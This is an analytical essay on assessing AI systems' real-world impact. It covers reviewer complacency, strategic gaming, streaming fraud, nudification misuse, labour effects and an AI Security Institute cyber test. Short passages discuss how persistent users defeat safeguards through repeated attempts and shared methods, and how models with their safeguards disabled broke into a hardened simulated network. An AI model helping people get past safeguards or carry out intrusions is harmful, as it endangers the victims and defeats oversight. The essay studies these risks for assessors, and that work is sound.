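The agency can reduce this risk by introducing the AI in whole offices instead of for some of each reviewer's claims. In a staggered rollout, it would choose at random which offices start first. If ten offices start in January and another ten a year later, the agency has a year to compare them. Organisations often introduce software in stages anyway, and everyone gets the system eventually. But once the last office starts, there are no offices without the AI left to compare against. The agency can then only compare offices that have used it for different lengths of time, such as two years and one.

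| Method | Main strength | Reactions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old cases | Compares systems on identical material | All of them |
| Short trial | Gives a fair comparison of immediate effects | Those that appear after it ends |
| Staggered rollout | Separates the AI's effect from seasonal and economic changes | Those that appear after the last office starts |
| Long follow-up | Can detect slow changes in habits and skills | Few, but other causes become harder to exclude |

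*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) argues that surveys, interviews and randomised trials often fail to capture relationships with AI that develop gradually, and recommends studying people over longer periods. It bases this on a workshop with 13 specialists, not on a test of the methods. The objection applies more to short trials than to randomisation, since a randomised rollout can last for years. A long study is harder to run, however, because the software may change several times before it ends. Planting errors every month and keeping a few offices on the old system for longer would give the agency useful results before the study ends.

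### The agency's revised estimate

Suppose that a staggered rollout shows claims rising by 20%, and that the planted errors show the catch rate falling to 30%. If the AI still errs on 6% of claims, the agency will make

1,200,000 × 6% × 70% = 50,400 wrong decisions a year.

Without the AI, its staff would have made 50,000. The static gain of 20,000 has become a loss of 400.

| Claims | Catch rate | Wrong decisions | Compared with no AI |
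|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 30,000 | 20,000 fewer |
| 1,200,000 | 50% | 36,000 | 14,000 fewer |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 42,000 | 8,000 fewer |
| 1,200,000 | 30% | 50,400 | 400 more |

Either change alone would have left some benefit, but together they eliminate it. With 1,200,000 claims, the break-even catch rate rises from 16.7% in the original screening to 30.6%.

A loss of 400 is too close to zero to show that the AI is harmful, and a catch rate of 30% may be too pessimistic. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the agency's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 50% to about 39%, the AI would still prevent about 6,000 wrong decisions a year. But finding polyps without help is a different task from spotting an AI's mistakes in benefit claims, so the agency shouldn't rely on the Polish figure once it has its own.

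The AI and its reviewers also have a lower error rate than the staff had, at 4.2% compared with 5%. The total number of errors is higher only because the agency decides more claims. The extra 200,000 claims produce 8,400 wrong decisions and 191,600 correct ones, some of which may give money to eligible people who would otherwise never have applied. Counting only wrong decisions leaves out that benefit. If the extra claims would have arrived without the AI, the staff would have made 60,000 mistakes across all claims, so the AI would prevent 9,600.

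Some of the gain could return if claimants learn to describe their circumstances more clearly. If this lowers the AI's error rate from 6% to 5%, the agency will make 42,000 wrong decisions, 8,000 fewer than without the AI. This estimate assumes that claimants don't use what they learn to get false claims approved.

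## Estimating how attackers and defenders respond

Some claimants may use what they learn about the AI to get false claims approved, and organised fraudsters may target it from the start. Their response is harder to estimate than a reviewer's gradual loss of attention, because they look for the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI wrongly approves an unusual kind of claim that made up ten of last year's million claims. In the agency's test, this flaw would add 0.001 percentage points to the error rate. A fraudster who discovers it can submit thousands of such claims, so the average error rate on old claims is a poor predictor of fraud.

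Attackers also adapt to defences, so if the agency closes one route, fraudsters will look for another. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people make those patterns obsolete.

Attackers face tradeoffs that limit what they do. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) notes that tax evaders may have to pay some tax to avoid an audit, and that spammers have to balance evading the filter against the original purpose of their message. An assessor can use these tradeoffs to estimate how far an attack is likely to go.

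### Publishing a rule that people can game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the problem as a game, a special case of performative prediction. An institution first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees it and can spend money or effort to change the details it relies on. In their example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school, and parents respond by buying books that nobody will read.

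Write *x* for a person's true details, *h*(*x*) for the correct decision, *f* for the published rule and Δ(*x*) for the details the person presents. The institution wants *f*(Δ(*x*)) to equal *h*(*x*) as often as possible. If acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, the person chooses the Δ(*x*) that maximises

*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)),

where *c* is the cost of the change. Someone facing rejection will therefore pay anything less than 2 to gain acceptance. The best rule is the one that gives the most correct decisions after everyone has responded.

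*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an institution raises its acceptance cutoff from 50 to 52. Suppose 100 people have scores from 1 to 100, one at each score, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that acceptance is worth $100 and each extra point costs $40, so people will buy at most two points.

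If the bar is 50, the people who score 48 and 49 buy enough points to get in, and the institution makes two errors. If the bar is 52, those two give up, the people who score 50 and 51 buy the points they now need, and the institution makes no errors. But the people who score 50 and 51 were already qualified, and they have to spend $120 between them to get in.

The advantage of the higher bar depends on how well the institution has judged the cost.

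| Cost per point | Points people will buy | Errors with the bar at 50 | Errors with the bar at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| $40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $110 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Setting the bar at 52 instead of 50 allows for people gaining two points. It reduces errors only if they can gain more than one point. As with macroeconomic feedback, an estimate of the reaction helps only if it is less than twice the true size.

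Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of spammers' costs was substantially wrong. This is encouraging, although the researchers modelled the spammers' reactions instead of observing them.

Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for costs of the form max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}, where *y* is the new details. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, they proved that no fast method can reliably get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that the simple form makes changing between any two sets of details free in one direction, which is unrealistic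 for students who are good at different things.

An agency might prefer to keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Regulations may also require the agency to explain how it decides.

### Gaming and real improvement

In this model, every change counts as gaming because the institution judges people on their original details. In practice, some people improve. If someone who scores 48 reaches 50 by studying, the institution is right to accept them, so an assessor who counts every response as gaming will overstate the harm.

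Claimants can also supply better evidence without becoming any more entitled to what they claim. Adding a genuine payslip that was missing helps the agency decide correctly, but a forged one makes that harder. The agency's logs would show more payslips in both cases, so it would have to check a sample against employers' records to detect forgeries.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines the burden that strict rules put on qualified people. This burden may be acceptable if the rule leads others to improve, but it can fall unevenly because some groups must pay more to change their details. In the example above, suppose gaining a point costs most people $40 but costs people who struggle with forms $110. The higher bar would then reject members of the second group who score 50 or 51, although they are qualified.

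### Fake listeners on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer began counting AI-generated songs in January 2025, when they made up roughly 10% of daily uploads. The share reached 34% by November 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the share passed half on peak days in June 2026, at about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks receive 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue.

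Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool according to how many plays each track gets. Fraudsters upload large numbers of songs, which AI makes cheap to produce, and use bots to play them. This takes money from musicians with real listeners.

The developer of a music generator could have foreseen this before release. Anyone could see how services shared out royalties, and fake plays didn't depend on AI. If AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for 2.55% of all streams, or about a third of the fraudulent 8%. Most of the fraud would then involve other music. (The calculation is rough, because the 3% comes from 2026 and the other figures from 2025.)

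Predicting the amount of harm would have been much harder, because it depended on how streaming services reacted. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, labels them and pays no royalties on fraudulent streams. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete AI tracks that fraudsters use and those that nobody has streamed for six months. It says AI tracks now have a minimal effect on musicians' royalties on its service. An assessor who forecast only the number of uploads would have overestimated the damage there. Deezer attributes AI tracks' small share of streams to keeping them out of recommendations, but listeners may also have little interest in most of them.

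Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting good results. It says the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks, which would be 180 of the 90,000 a day. But according to Michigan Public (2025), the research team itself said that the detector recognised only songs from certain generators and that people could get around it. Deezer has since reported progress in detecting songs from unfamiliar generators. If fraudsters switched to a generator that the detector couldn't recognise, Deezer's count of AI uploads would miss their songs, and the problem might appear to be shrinking.

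### Image editing and the EU's ban

Ordinary users as well as organised criminals misused AI image editing. In May 2026 the EU agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to global outrage over nude images of people that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced without their consent.

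Strategic classification is less useful here because these users wanted an image, not a favourable decision. An assessor has to ask how many people want a prohibited image and how easily they could get one. Apps made for this purpose already existed, which was clear evidence of demand. An assessment that considered foreseeable misuse should have identified the danger, even if it couldn't have predicted how many people would try.

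Developers can test before release how often their safeguards block prohibited requests, but they also have to account for people who keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). People may also share methods that work, so the safeguard could block a smaller percentage of attempts after release. A safeguard that does well in a test of single requests may therefore fail often when millions of people can use the system.

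The EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It also covers systems that companies market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*), so developers of general image editors have to anticipate what their users will do. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards.

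An assessor would also have to estimate the effect of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, and would have been wrong to assume that the websites would disappear when it took effect. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, however. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

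### A hacking test without defenders

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a test of AI attackers on a simulated company network with no active defenders. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the network as having strong security controls and no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

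The result is strong evidence that careful network design isn't enough to keep such a model out, but it doesn't show how likely an attack on a real company would be to succeed. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the researchers disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance in public use.

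Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. The simulated network was small and had no real users or outdated systems, whereas a typical company has plenty of both. AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

An assessor can't account for active defence by multiplying AISI's result by a fixed discount, because the discount depends on how fast and cheap attacks are. In a made-up example, a security team has a 10% chance each hour of stopping an intruder, so an attack that lasts 15.4 hours succeeds about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4). But an attacker could make ten attempts for about $1,680, and if the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 89%. The real chance would probably be lower, because failed attempts would alert the team.

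Defenders use AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project that maintains Linux's core software had patched more than 1,000 in a month. As of 3 November, experts hadn't seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit vulnerabilities.

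Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true, since AI-assisted attacks may partly replace other attacks. But an assessor who relies on published incident reports may be using information that is months old. The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, so organisations that neglect basic security may be at more risk than a test on a hardened network would suggest. The agency concludes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) that AI's progress changes the risks for all organisations.

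### Whether to count defences in advance

There is a good argument that assessments should count society's capacity to adapt. The harm from an AI capability depends on how many people misuse it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success causes. A developer's safeguards mainly limit misuse of its own model, while software patches, fraud detection and faster recovery reduce the damage from other models too, including those with no safeguards. An assessment that left out these defenses would exaggerate the danger of many systems. It would also omit the benefit of a model that helps defenders more than attackers.

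The main objection is that assessors may credit defences that nobody has built yet. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked, but defenders often have no clear sign of success. A mistaken defensive action can also shut down the systems it was meant to protect, so a human has to weigh each action. The NCSC is developing AI defences for government networks, but Chismon warns other organisations not to wait for such technology.

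The timing of a defence can matter as much as its quality. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while new skills and laws take weeks, months or years. Deezer's head of research told Michigan Public that its detector took two and a half years to develop. If misuse causes harm *H* each month, and a defence that prevents a share *e* of it arrives after *m* months, the total harm over *T* months is

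*H* × [*T* − *e* × (*T* − *m*)].

With 100 units of harm a month and a defence that prevents 80% of it, the total harm over two years is 480 units if the defence is ready at release, 1,440 if it arrives a year late, and 2,400 if it never arrives. An assessor who assumed the defence would be ready at release could therefore underestimate the harm by a factor of three or five.

An assessor can reasonably count a defence that already works at its measured effectiveness, but should remember that attackers will adapt to it. For a planned defence, the assessor should calculate the harm with and without it, give evidence for the date it is expected, and check who will have it, because a small charity may not be able to hire the security team that a large bank might.

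### Fraud against the benefits agency

Changes in how claimants and reviewers behave had already raised the agency's expected total to 50,400 wrong decisions a year. Suppose fraudsters then learn which false claims the AI tends to accept, and their tailored claims add 6,000 wrong payments. The agency retrains the AI on the fraud it detects, which cuts the added wrong payments to 3,000.

| Stage | Wrong decisions a year | Compared with no AI |
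|---|---|---|
| Before tailored fraud | 50,400 | 400 more |
| With tailored fraud | 56,400 | 6,400 more |
| After retraining | 53,400 | 3,400 more |

Careless checking makes the fraud worse. If reviewers caught 30% of the AI's errors and 6,000 wrong payments still went out, the AI must have approved about 8,600 false claims. If reviewers had still been catching 50%, only about 4,300 would have been paid.

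Retraining may not work as well as the table suggests. If fraudsters adapted and the addition climbed steadily from 3,000 back to 6,000 over the following year, it would average 4,500, for a total of 54,900. A stricter AI could also harm honest claimants, as the higher bar did in the earlier example. If it instead caused 3,000 more wrong refusals, or one for every 400 of the agency's current 1,200,000 claims, the total would return to 56,400. The agency would have traded wrong payments for wrong refusals, which may do people more harm.

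Before release, the agency could ask its fraud investigators how much criminals could gain from a false claim, and have independent testers look for false claims that the AI accepts. Neither step would show how many people will attempt fraud. A small pilot might not either, because fraudsters have little reason to study a system that handles only a few claims.

The agency can still compare the possible fraud with the benefit it expects. In the milder case, where the catch rate fell to about 39%, the AI prevented about 6,000 wrong decisions a year. Without retraining, 6,000 fraudulent payments would cancel that benefit. If investigators consider that many plausible, the agency should strengthen its checks before release, even if it can't say whether there will be 2,000 or 10,000.

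## Estimating effects on jobs, wages and markets

The benefits agency has so far counted only wrong decisions, which leaves out the effects on its own staff. If the AI lets it decide claims with fewer people, the agency also has to estimate how many jobs will disappear, who would have held them, and whether pay will change for people who work elsewhere. Economists usually start these estimates by looking at individual tasks, because AI rarely does everything a job involves.

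### From tasks to jobs

Suppose the agency employs 3,000 people to decide claims. They read evidence, calculate payments, call claimants and deal with unusual cases. The table, which again uses made-up figures, shows step by step how the AI's abilities affect the number of posts the agency needs.

| Step | Assumption | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | None | 3,000 |
| Tasks the AI can do | They fill 60% of staff time | 1,200 |
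| Tasks worth automating | Unusual cases, 10% of staff time, would cost more to automate than to decide by hand | 1,500 |
| Replacement or assistance | Checking the AI's work takes back a third of the time saved | 2,000 |
| Demand | Claims rise by 20% | 2,400 |

The agency would cut 600 posts. Someone who stopped after the first step would have predicted 1,800.

Economists use the term "exposure" for the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. An exposure score covers only the first step, so it can't predict job losses by itself. The third step depends partly on managers, who could keep all 3,000 staff and have them spend the time saved on home visits or difficult cases.

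The fourth step depends on how strongly demand responds. The agency would need its original 3,000 staff only if claims rose by 50%. A company can increase demand by cutting its prices. If wages make up 60% of a company's costs and AI reduces the labour in each product by a third, its costs fall by 20%, ignoring the price of the AI. The company must then sell 50% more to keep all its staff. If it cuts its prices by the same 20%, that means sales must rise by about 1.8% for every 1% cut in price. Customers respond that strongly to price cuts on some products, but not on most necessities.

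Companies may also keep the savings. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for France's central bank. The firms expected AI to make them more productive over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but they didn't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, customers will have little reason to buy more unless the products improve.

Earlier French evidence was more favourable to workers. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) studied firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and found that employment and sales rose afterwards. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had rated as replaceable by AI. It rose where firms used AI for computer security, but fell where they used it for administrative processes. The benefits agency's system is an administrative use,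 so the average increase is weak evidence that the system would raise employment.

New work is the last step, and the table omits it because much of it would appear outside the agency. The AI's supplier may hire engineers, and law firms may hire people to handle appeals. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, points out that jobs created by earlier technological revolutions made up for those that disappeared, which is a reason not to treat 600 lost posts as 600 people permanently out of work. But that history doesn't show whether a 55-year-old caseworker will get one of the new jobs, or how long the wait will be.

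### A formula for the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned the same sequence into a forecast for the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). For small changes, the gain in productivity is approximately

share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

If tasks that account for 2% of GDP become 10% cheaper, for example, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Acemoglu's inputs for the following ten years were:

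- AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- About 23% of those would be worth automating within the decade, which leaves 4.6% of tasks.
- AI would save 27% of labour costs in those tasks, the average from two experiments. Labour made up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as routine writing and customer support.

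The formula's inputs go out of date faster than the formula. The exposure figure relied on ratings of what language models could do in 2023, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. Abilities have changed quickly since then, with scores on software engineering benchmarks rising from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024 alone (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026). Because the formula multiplies its inputs, errors in them compound. Doubling the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the saving would raise the ten-year gain eightfold, to about 5.3%.

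In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with other published values for the inputs. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024).

The formula also misses new products and any acceleration of scientific research, because it values only savings on tasks that people already do. It is an approximation for small changes, and would become unreliable if AI took over a large part of the economy. According to a review by BNP Paribas, many later studies instead feed an assumed rise in productivity into a model of the whole economy. This captures more of the feedback, but the result still depends on the assumed rise.

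So far, productivity gains are easier to find in some firms than in national statistics. Genre and Parpais found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, and that 31% of those users (about a fifth of all firms in the survey's scope) had already seen productivity gains. Another DG Trésor paper describes AI's effect on growth as still barely visible.

The formula's main limitation for an impact assessment is that it estimates output, not jobs or pay. It would produce the same estimate whether a 14% saving came from dismissing staff or from the same staff doing more.

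### What employment records showed by 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings made with the language model GPT-4, and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

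They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the two most exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have reached 110% of its original level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is about 19% (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers in occupations with the same exposure scores showed no comparable gap.

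AI may explain much of this shortfall. The shortfall was 15% by the same measure in July 2025, and it kept widening long after US interest rates had peaked. It remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations. They also used Anthropic's records to compare occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude with those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the most automation, while the occupations with the most collaborative use showed no similar pattern.

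However, exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and they employ more graduates. In one version of the analysis, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education, exposure to interest rates and working from home reduced the difference to 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI may hurt graduates by being good at what they learned at university. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that they haven't estimated a causal effect. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who examined an earlier version of the study, consider the AI explanation flawed.

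A second test, *Generative AI*, published by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in October 2026, compared permanent contracts in France between occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the study combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with the central bank's survey of firms. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account any need for expertise, physical presence and human contact.

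| Permanent contracts, ages 21–29, change since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Hiring fell, but departures fell nearly as much. Suppose an exposed occupation hired 100 young people in 2022 and lost 100. With the changes in the table, it would now hire 72 and lose 77, so it would shrink by 5 people a year. If departures had not fallen, it would shrink by 28. Much of the drop in hiring could therefore be due to people staying in their jobs, which leaves fewer vacancies. That is still bad for someone looking for a first job. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

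There is little evidence that AI has reduced employment in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, which discusses the agency's figures, adds that businesses had been hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (reported in MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). TD Economics found that workers in jobs that AI seems likely to replace had done much better in Canada than in the United States since late 2022.

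The same AI products were on sale in all three countries, so their technical ability alone can't determine employment. An assessor who applied the American 19% to a Canadian employer would probably be wrong. But the American and French results both suggest looking at hiring first.

If 10% of the benefits agency's staff leave each year, the agency could cut 600 posts in a little over two years without dismissing anyone. An official asked whether the project will have major impacts on staff, as the Canadian questionnaire does, might think of current employees and honestly answer "No". But future applicants would lose out, and they are not on any staff list. The agency should therefore forecast how many people it would have hired without the AI, by age and grade, as well as how many it will dismiss.

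### Cover letters that stopped working

Market reactions can cancel out the gain that each user of an AI system appears to get. On Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers apply, a letter tailored to the job used to suggest that the applicant was capable and had made an effort. Economists call this a signal, and it works only while weaker applicants find it harder to produce.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a freelancing platform that gave some freelancers an AI tool for writing cover letters. It compares changes among freelancers who had access with changes among those who didn't. The tool made letters match job posts more closely, as its developers intended. But the correlation between a tailored letter and a response from the employer fell by 52% after the tool was introduced. The fall was immediate, and larger for experienced employers.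 Employers started to rely more on applicants' work histories.

The tool would have looked successful in an assessment that scored only the letters, and it might have in a small trial too. Suppose an employer contacts 20 of every 100 applicants, and the first applicant to use the tool raises their chance of being contacted from 20% to 30%. Because the employer still contacts only 20 people, that gain lowers other applicants' chances. If all 100 use the tool, the average chance remains 20%.

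The number of people hired may stay the same while the mix of abilities among them changes. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) modeled the same market, with workers choosing how much effort to put into an application and employers inferring ability from the result. They fitted the model to the platform's data and then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

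Those figures describe an extreme case, because Cui and colleagues found that letters lost only about half of their connection with employers' responses. Employers who find other good signals would lose less. But if employers rely on work histories instead, a capable newcomer with no past jobs might do worse than before, even with a better letter.

These effects are strongest when people compete for a fixed number of places, as they do for jobs, university admission or social housing. The benefits agency pays everyone who qualifies, so one claimant's better application doesn't take money from another. If the agency had a fixed budget and paid only the strongest applications, it would face the same problem as the freelance market.

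### Comparing users with non-users

Competition also undermines randomised trials, the usual way of measuring an effect. In these trials, researchers give a tool to some people and compare them with others who didn't get it, assuming that the tool has no effect on the second group. If users take jobs that non-users would have got, the non-users do worse than if the tool didn't exist, and the difference between the groups exaggerates the benefit. Economists call effects on people outside the treated group spillovers.

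Crépon, Duflo and colleagues measured spillovers in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They studied a programme that gave educated young job seekers intensive help with finding work, and randomised it in two stages:

1. They took 235 local areas, spread over ten of France's administrative regions, and randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each would receive an offer of help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
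2. Within each area, they randomly chose which people would receive the offer.

Researchers can compare people who received no offer in areas with the programme to people in areas without it. The difference shows whether the programme harmed those who received no offer.

A hypothetical example shows how much the second comparison can matter. Suppose 40% of job seekers find work in areas without the programme. In an area with the programme, half of the 1,000 job seekers receive help. Of these, 43% find work, compared with 38% of the rest. The ordinary comparison gives a gain of 5 percentage points, which suggests 25 extra jobs for the 500 people helped. But 405 people find work in total (215 with help and 190 without), compared with 400 if there were no programme. The programme therefore creates 5 jobs and moves 10 from people without help to people with it.

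The real programme followed a similar pattern. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. Part of this gain came from jobs that would otherwise have gone to other job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce, and the gain didn't last. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

A job platform could test an AI writing tool in the same way, by giving it to different shares of applicants in different cities or types of work. If the platform plans to give everyone the tool, the most informative comparison is between markets where everybody has it and markets where nobody does. But the method needs many markets that barely interact. A translator in one city can apply for remote work in another, so a worldwide platform may have too few separate markets for a precise estimate.

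Spillovers also complicate the employment evidence. Aghion and colleagues found that firms grew after adopting AI, but some of that growth may have come from competitors that shrank. The French finding that intensive users employ about as many people as other firms could hide job losses if AI reduced employment at both kinds of firm, through competition or because suppliers lost orders. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that spillovers can distort comparisons of adopters with other firms, as can the fact that firms choose whether to adopt.

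Comparing occupations doesn't remove the difficulty. If two occupations have 100 young workers each and five move from the exposed one to the other, the counts become 95 and 105, a gap of 10 although nobody has lost a job. Such moves may account for part of the American shortfall. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline elsewhere. That growth might have happened anyway, so the data can't show how many people moved because of AI. But the 19% doesn't measure the share of young workers whom AI has put out of work.

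### One agency or five hundred

Wage effects raise a different difficulty because they depend on how many employers act at once. Suppose the agency is in a country with 30 million workers earning an average of $40,000 a year. Its 600 posts are 0.002% of employment. If each 1% fall in the demand for workers lowers wages by 0.5%, average pay falls by 0.001%, or 40 cents a year, which an assessor would reasonably round to zero.

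If 500 similar employers do the same, they cut 300,000 posts, or 1% of employment. Wages fall by 0.5%, which costs each worker $200 a year and all workers together about $6 billion. That is $12 million per employer, half the $24 million in pay for the 600 posts each one cut. This $6 billion loss could be missing from all 500 assessments if each reports no effect on wages.

This arithmetic exaggerates the loss to society, because lower wages also mean lower costs for employers, and perhaps lower taxes or prices. The lost wages are a transfer from workers to others, which may still matter a great deal to a government concerned with inequality. The arithmetic also treats the country as one labour market. If the agency's 600 posts were all in a town with 6,000 office jobs, they would be 10% of those jobs, and the agency would have good reason to estimate the local effect itself.

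The estimate also leaves out how workers, employers and markets would adjust. Some of the 300,000 would move into other occupations, employers there could offer lower wages, and cheaper services might create demand elsewhere. A general equilibrium is a state in which wages, prices and quantities in all connected markets have adjusted to a change. No single employer can observe these adjustments, but *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, argues that AI's final effect on wages and employment depends on them, including where employers displace workers and where they need more.

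Only the deploying organisation knows which tasks it will automate, how many vacancies it will leave unfilled and whether it will retrain staff. But it doesn't know what other employers plan, and if 500 employers each modelled the economy separately, the work would be expensive and the models inconsistent.

A developer can see how many different customers use its model. Anthropic's published records, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on, show which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude and how often they hand them over completely. A developer could also forecast what its next model will be able to do. But it usually can't see its customers' payrolls or what they do with a rival's model. It also has a commercial interest in the results, though it isn't obvious which results it would prefer, since it may want to assure the public that jobs are safe while telling customers how much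 labour they will save.

A public body is best placed of the three to estimate wages and total employment. It can combine tax or payroll records from all employers, use one baseline, and run macroeconomic models like those the Congressional Budget Office uses for large bills. The French study shows that a central bank can link official employment records to a survey of AI use, but it measured past changes, and forecasting would be harder. A public estimate would arrive too late for many purchases. A government that wants to promote AI, or to blame it for unemployment, might also pressure the estimators.

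Splitting the work would use what each party knows. Deployers would report positions, planned hires and the tasks they automate, developers would report use by occupation, and the public body would estimate the combined effect. The public body should ask deployers for these facts rather than how many jobs AI has eliminated, because DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes use AI as a pretext for redundancies.

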